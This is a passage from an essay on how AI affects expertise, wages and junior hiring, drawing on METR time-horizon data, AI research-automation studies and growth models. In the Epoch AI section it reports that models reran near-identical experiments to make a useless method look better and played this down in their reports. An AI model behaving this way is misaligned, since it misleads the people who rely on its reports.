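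All these studies concern beginners who already have a job or a place at law school. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) raises the wider problem that today's gains from AI come mainly from experts who developed their judgment before AI existed, while firms are hiring fewer of the juniors who would eventually replace them.

Firms have a financial reason to do this. Suppose a junior lawyer earns $80,000 a year and drafts documents worth the same amount, so the firm can train the lawyer at no extra cost. If AI can produce those documents for $20,000, keeping the junior costs the firm $60,000 a year more than using AI. The expense might pay off once the junior becomes a good senior lawyer, but by then another firm could hire that person without having paid for the training. The junior could accept $20,000 a year in return for the experience, but few people could afford to.

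Hiring fewer beginners would take a long time to reduce the supply of experts. A profession that hired 4,000 beginners a year, half of whom became seniors after ten years and then worked for another twenty, would have 40,000 seniors. If it cut hiring by a quarter, the number of seniors would stay the same for ten years and then fall gradually, reaching 30,000 after thirty years. With an elasticity of demand of 2 and no other changes, the price of their judgment would then be about 15 percent higher.

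Higher pay for directing AI might therefore last much longer than the earlier premiums for a high-school education and standard computer skills. Those premiums shrank because many more people learned the skills. If learning to direct AI requires a junior job that no longer exists, few newcomers will be able to learn it.

Some of this loss might correct itself. Young people can choose occupations where beginners still get useful experience, and some may accept low starting pay for the prospect of high pay later. AI might also supply some of the know-how that people used to gain on the job, although that would give them less reason to learn it.

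*Automation Learning and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) models how learning on the job, automation and the move from worker to manager affect one another. The same economy can settle into a state where people learn a lot at work or one where they learn little. In the high-learning state, cheaper automation makes people better off because it leads to more learning. In the low-learning state, it pushes the economy into what the paper calls a "human-capital trap". The model's remedy is a tax on the profits from automation, combined with a subsidy for what managers spend on maintaining the frontier of tasks. The model does not establish which state today's economies are in.

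## Whether AI will take over the directing too

A shortage of people who have learned to direct AI would matter less if AI could do the directing itself. The case for expecting this has three steps:

1. Earlier machines could not choose goals or judge results, so people kept those tasks, which became more valuable.
2. AI can increasingly do both.
3. AI may therefore automate the tasks that earlier technologies made more valuable.

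### What earlier machines left to people

The managers of a cotton mill chose which cloth to weave, and an accountant with a spreadsheet chose which scenarios to run. Some machines could check their own work in a narrow sense. By the mid-nineteenth century, some power looms had a device that stopped the loom when a thread broke, so weavers no longer had to watch for broken threads. But an engineer had decided what the device should check for, and no loom could detect that customers had tired of a pattern.

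Machines have taken over small parts of the directing before, and people have moved on to direct something larger. Weavers watched more looms, and aircraft designers stopped drawing and compared more designs. AI might repeat this, for example by checking code while programmers decide which products to build. But people can only move up if there is a higher level at which they are still better than the machine, and there might be no such level if AI has people's general abilities.

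### How long a task AI can finish

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures how well they work alone by their "time horizon". It collects tasks, mostly in software, and measures or estimates how long each one takes a skilled person. A model with a two-hour time horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the model itself needs.

The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. They now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Between 2019 and 2025 it doubled about every seven months. At the current pace it would grow tenfold in a year, reaching about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, by November 2027.

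The trend in the length of tasks AI can complete is more certain than the lengths themselves. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) lists 228 tasks in its January 2026 set. Only 31 of them would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied how METR handles the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons themselves wrong by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

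In all these tasks, a person chose the goal and a way to score the result. The AI has to plan the steps, notice its mistakes and try something else, so a long task requires it to do some directing, but not to decide what is worth doing.

Real assignments are also messier than test tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) looked at the length of task that AI completes 80 percent of the time, and compared METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their own companies. He estimated that the trend implied 26.7 hours for the best models in September 2026, 133 times OpenAI's figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Part of the gap arises because the two companies had not measured the best models on the trend. When Naam matched the models, the trend was still 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

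Some of the remaining gap may come from the assignments rather than the AI. If an employee asks an AI system to fix the problem a customer mentioned last week, nobody without access to that conversation could do it. If one assignment in five were impossible like this, even a perfect system would succeed at most 80 percent of the time. Naam also has much less data on Anthropic, whose models may be ahead.

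### Choosing a question and judging an answer

METR's November update also tested judgment directly. Models designed new tests of AI, none of which METR's staff found useful, and they graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. But according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR now rates models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

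A research project requires even more judgment. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central questions of two papers that other researchers had not yet published. They gave each question to an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, along with six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

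The agents did all the engineering without help, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They proposed ideas close to those of the original researchers, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

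The agents also had other AI systems review their drafts, and in dozens of rounds the reviewers never accepted one. These reviewers raised many of the problems that the human graders later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach.

Two projects are a small sample. The graders also knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own methods. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, repeated one of the projects and went wrong in nearly all the same ways. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

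Owen and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, used a result that is easier to score in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training method that would match one in a recent paper neither model had seen, and gave each 3,000 hours on AI chips. The best attempt achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement. Both models also reran nearly identical experiments so that a lucky run would make a useless method look better, and played this down in their reports, so anyone who assigned them research would have had to check their work.

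The test also included two newer models whose training data probably contained the paper. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by rebuilding part of the published method, but still fell short of the original. The test therefore cannot show whether these models could have invented the method, but it suggests that carrying out a known idea well remains difficult for them.

Epoch AI also tried AI on its staff's regular work, which includes graphic design and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models earned 65 percent of the available marks on average. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that in November none of six models, including the two strongest public ones, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

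A likely reason for the difference is that companies can train AI by trial and error when a computer can check each attempt. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where such checks are possible. AI may improve more slowly at choosing research questions, because nobody can quickly check whether a question was worth asking.

AI may keep getting better at directing work. Anthropic tested whether Claude could pick a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's score rose from 51 percent in November 2025 to 64 percent in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The test covers single decisions at moments when the researcher may have been struggling, and making these is much easier than planning a whole project, but it is one of the few direct measurements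 of AI choosing what to do.

### How much research Claude leads

Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of its own research AI does, with a method it published in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The method uses a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. One step below full autonomy, AI "leads" a task, meaning it does most of the work from a high-level request while people supervise.

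In August 2026, Claude led about 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. It did none of the work fully autonomously. To reach these figures, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from a month of work logs, messages and documents, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated the AI's part in it.

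Claude might overrate its own work, and tasks that leave no written trace, such as a conversation about which project to drop, are probably missing. More importantly, when Claude leads a task, a person still chooses the task and judges the result, so the 26 percent measures how much work people hand to AI in large pieces, not how much AI directs.

In a separate study, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress. According to a summary by Globaia, the company had probably been improving its models about twice as fast as before, and METR attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to AI. METR thought the true pace could plausibly be 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Most of the gain came from AI assisting researchers rather than working on its own. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the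 evidence METR found most informative, so readers cannot check much of this.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much researchers' work must increase for AI progress to double in speed. Better models come partly from more computing power and partly from better ideas, so ideas must arrive two to three times as fast. Finding ideas takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power stays fixed, doubling researchers' work raises the flow of ideas only by a factor of √2, so getting two to three times as many ideas takes four to nine times as much work. Cotra puts the current multiple at perhaps ten, because good ideas also get harder to find.

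If that is right, AI makes each researcher's decisions far more valuable, as the claim about directing predicts. A scarce input would also limit the gain, since a tenfold increase in research work would only double overall progress.

### Why better judgment might not mean replacement

Even if AI judges well, employers may still want a person to make the decision. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that a tool has to be nearly flawless to automate a task but can help an expert even if it makes many mistakes. An investment agent that is right 95 percent of the time could lose a client's savings in the other 5 percent, but a financial adviser who reads its suggestions can ignore the bad ones. The researchers expect AI to be more effective as a collaborator than as a replacement in most expert work, because it doesn't follow fixed rules and is harder to trust than ordinary software.

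This protects the adviser only if the adviser can recognise the bad suggestions and still looks for them. In Huang and colleagues' model, even good checkers stop looking once errors are rare. Employers will also compare AI with people, who make mistakes too. Where errors are easy to fix, as in a first draft or a product description, AI doesn't need to be flawless to replace someone.

Autor gave another reason for optimism in 2024, arguing that rich countries, with their low birth rates, are more likely to run out of workers than jobs. That makes mass unemployment less likely, but it does not guarantee that jobs will pay well, as the growing number of worse-paid inventory clerks shows.

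### Pay while an essential task stays human

Economic models can show what would happen to pay if AI did take over the directing. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, treat AI as the latest stage of two centuries of automation. They begin with a simple model by the economist Joseph Zeira, in which output per worker grows in the long run at this rate:

growth = g/(1 − α)

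Here g is productivity growth, and α is the share of tasks that machines do, which is also the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. If g is 1 percent and machines do a third of the tasks, growth is 1.5 percent a year. If they do two thirds, it is 3 percent. Growth and the owners' share should therefore have risen as automation spread, but both were roughly constant for most of the twentieth century.

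Aghion and colleagues resolve this with an observation by William Baumol. As farming and manufacturing became more productive, people spent a smaller share of their income on farm and factory goods and a larger share on services that were hard to improve. Growth then depends on the essential work that is still slow to improve. Even if machines do nearly everything, much of the income can go to the people who do the rest.

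A small version of this model shows the effect on wages. Suppose all tasks are equally important and hard to substitute for one another, with an elasticity of substitution of one half. A machine does as much as a worker in any task it can do. If machines can do a share β of the tasks and there are K machines for each worker, output per worker (Y) and the wage (w) are:

Y = 1/[β²/K + (1 − β)²]

w = [(1 − β) × Y]²

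The wage without machines is 1.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Wage with 4 machines per worker | Wage with 16 machines per worker |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| 80% | 1.0 | 6.3 |
| 90% | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Wages rise at first, because machines make everything plentiful except the work people do. As machines become able to do more tasks, workers crowd into the few that are left and the machines are spread over more tasks, so the workers' contribution is no longer scarce. With four machines per worker, the wage falls back to its starting level of 1 once machines can do 80 percent of the tasks. At 90 percent, there aren't enough machines for all the tasks they can do, so people still do some of those tasks, at the same pay as a machine. With 16 machines per worker, the wage at 80 percent is more than six times its starting level.

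### Pay when machines can do everything

The bottom row of the table matches the pessimistic case in Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh's scenarios for the transition to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do every task people can. In their model, machines take over increasingly complex tasks. Wages can rise forever if there are always enough tasks too complex for machines, but they collapse if human abilities have a limit and machines reach it. Wages can also fall before that if automation spreads faster than firms can build machines, as in the column with four machines per worker.

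In his 2025 paper *We Won't Be Missed*, Pascual Restrepo considers what happens once machines can do everything. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which the economy needs to keep growing, from accessory work, which it doesn't. In his model, machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, though people may keep some accessory work. A worker then earns what it would cost to have computers do the same job, and labour's share of income falls toward zero.

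In the table's bottom row, each worker and each machine adds 1 to output, so with 16 machines per worker, output per worker is 17 and workers receive about 6 percent of it. With 1,000 machines per worker they receive 0.1 percent, though the wage is 1 in both cases. Workers would be no poorer than before the machines arrived, but they would earn far less than at the peak, and nearly all the gains from growth would go to whoever owned the machines.

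In these models, wages rise while some essential task needs people and firms build machines quickly enough to keep up as machines become able to do more tasks. Wages fall when machines take over the last essential task that needed people, and can then stall indefinitely while output grows. Korinek and Suh add that wages could fall further if production also needs something in fixed supply, such as land. A growing number of machines would then compete with people for it, and a worker's pay would buy less.

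### Agents that work alone and agents that only advise

These averages hide differences between workers. Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs studied these differences in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2025), using a model in which less knowledgeable people do routine work and pass the problems they cannot solve to experts. AI can be autonomous and do the work itself, or non-autonomous and only give advice.

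Suppose a senior engineer checks ten assignments a day. Each checked assignment is worth $200, and the junior engineer who did it receives $150, so the senior keeps $500 a day. If autonomous AI can do an assignment for $20, the senior can give all ten to AI and keep $1,800, at least until other seniors do the same and bring down the price. Juniors who want the work then have to compete with AI that does it for $20 an assignment.

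Now suppose the AI can only answer the questions that juniors used to take to the senior, and costs $20 an assignment. A junior can then finish an assignment without the senior and keep $180. The senior loses the $500 and has to find something else to do.

Ide and Talamàs reach the same conclusion in general. Autonomous AI mainly benefits the most knowledgeable people, while AI that only advises benefits the least knowledgeable. Limiting AI's autonomy would also lower total output. The model helps explain why a chat assistant helped beginners most in the customer-support study, while people with more expertise seem to do better at directing agents. If the agents also learned what the experts know, the experts would be in the juniors' position.

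### Months and decades

How quickly AI learns to direct could matter almost as much as whether it does. American high schools took about fifty years to bring down the pay premium for white-collar work, and weavers in Lowell waited about as long for higher pay. At its current pace, METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete, would double about 13 times during a four-year degree.

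Fast progress in AI can make training a bad investment. Suppose a course costs a worker $40,000 in fees and lost pay and raises their pay by $10,000 a year, so it pays for itself after four years. If AI can do the task the course taught after only three years, the worker has lost $10,000. Workers who expect this won't take the course, and firms that expect it won't pay for one.

Nelson and Phelps's model seems to imply the opposite, since faster change makes quick learners more valuable. For the same two farmers, raising the growth of best practice from 2 to 50 percent a year would raise the better-educated farmer's lead from 17 to 83 percent. But that farmer would be at only 17 percent of the best-practice level, and the other at only 9 percent. The model also assumes that new methods always need a person to put them into use, which is the assumption in dispute.

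Forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress at least once. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. A model released within weeks had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, as she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, though the plausible range was 5 to 66 hours. By November the best models had passed her year-end prediction on METR's newer tasks.

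Firms may not use AI for everything it can do, however. Martha Gimbel and colleagues at the Budget Lab at Yale pointed out in 2025 that computers took nearly a decade after their release to become common in offices, and longer to change how people worked there. Most firms can start using AI on the computers they already own, without paying for a new factory, but they still have to redraw jobs and decide whom to hold responsible for mistakes. Any delay could give people time to adjust, but it would protect their pay only while it lasted.

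### Five kinds of technology

People can also influence what kind of AI gets built. Acemoglu and colleagues sort technologies into five kinds and argue that only one always makes workers' expertise more valuable. The table adds an example of each.

| Kind | Case | What happens to workers' expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | Electric cable stripper | Electricians work faster, but may earn less if prices fall enough |
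| Capital-augmenting | Faster power loom | Depends on how much more cloth customers buy and how many weavers it takes |
| Automating | Automatic telephone exchange | Operators' skill is no longer needed |
| Expertise-levelling | Maps on a phone | More people can drive passengers, but knowing the streets earns less |
| New task-creating | Aeroplane | Aircraft design becomes a specialised occupation |

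The other four can be worth having, but they can also hurt people who already have the expertise. New tasks instead create demand for expertise that nobody yet supplies.

They think private firms invest too little in AI that creates new tasks, and they consider nine possible policies, including changes to the tax code, more competition between technology firms and legal protection for workers' expertise. They give three reasons for the low investment. Employers see a quicker return from cutting labour costs, and developers tend to continue in the direction they have already taken. The third reason is ideological, since many computer scientists regard a machine that exceeds all human abilities as their field's highest goal.

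However, new tasks help workers only if people do them. A company that uses AI to design medicines might need specialists to check the designs, but if AI can immediately learn to check them, it will do the new task instead. The one kind of technology that is always good for workers, the kind that creates new tasks, therefore depends on people staying better than AI at some of those tasks.

### Agents built for collaboration

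In *Steering AI Beyond Automation* (2026), Stanford economist Gabriel Unger and computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who also worked on the study of AI agents doing research, propose a research programme for AI that people can work with. They do not oppose all automation, but they think too much research aims at replacing people and the technical problems of collaboration get too little attention.

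One of those problems is that most AI systems show only a finished result. Unger and Narayanan want "white box" agents, which show their sources, assumptions, methods and uncertainties as they work, so that a person can step in. They imagine a world without open-source software, in which coding agents had learned to produce finished programs that no human could read. Programmers could not have edited or corrected those programs, and Unger and Narayanan think the agents would have replaced programmers instead of making them more capable. In their view, lawyers, doctors and many scientists are already close to that position, because few public records show step by step how people in those fields work.

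Another problem is speed. Someone who waits twenty minutes for each answer from a colleague can at best hand over the task, because the two can't hold a conversation. Agents that respond in real time would let people change course while the work is under way.

This programme assumes that the aim of the research affects who benefits. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb doubt that the aim matters that much, because AI that copies a rare skill can make the people who lacked it more productive. Coding agents, too, were meant to replace one person's work but became something for another person to direct. Companies built them to carry out long assignments with little supervision, yet in Anthropic's records people still made most of the decisions about what to do.

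The same data can also serve both purposes. Unger and Narayanan describe a rush to record how professionals work, by specialist firms such as Mercor and by technology companies such as Meta, which has studied its own employees. The records are mostly meant for automating work, but they could also teach agents to work in steps that people can follow. Conversely, if a lawyer corrects a white-box agent at each step, a company could use the record of those corrections to train an agent that works without the lawyer.
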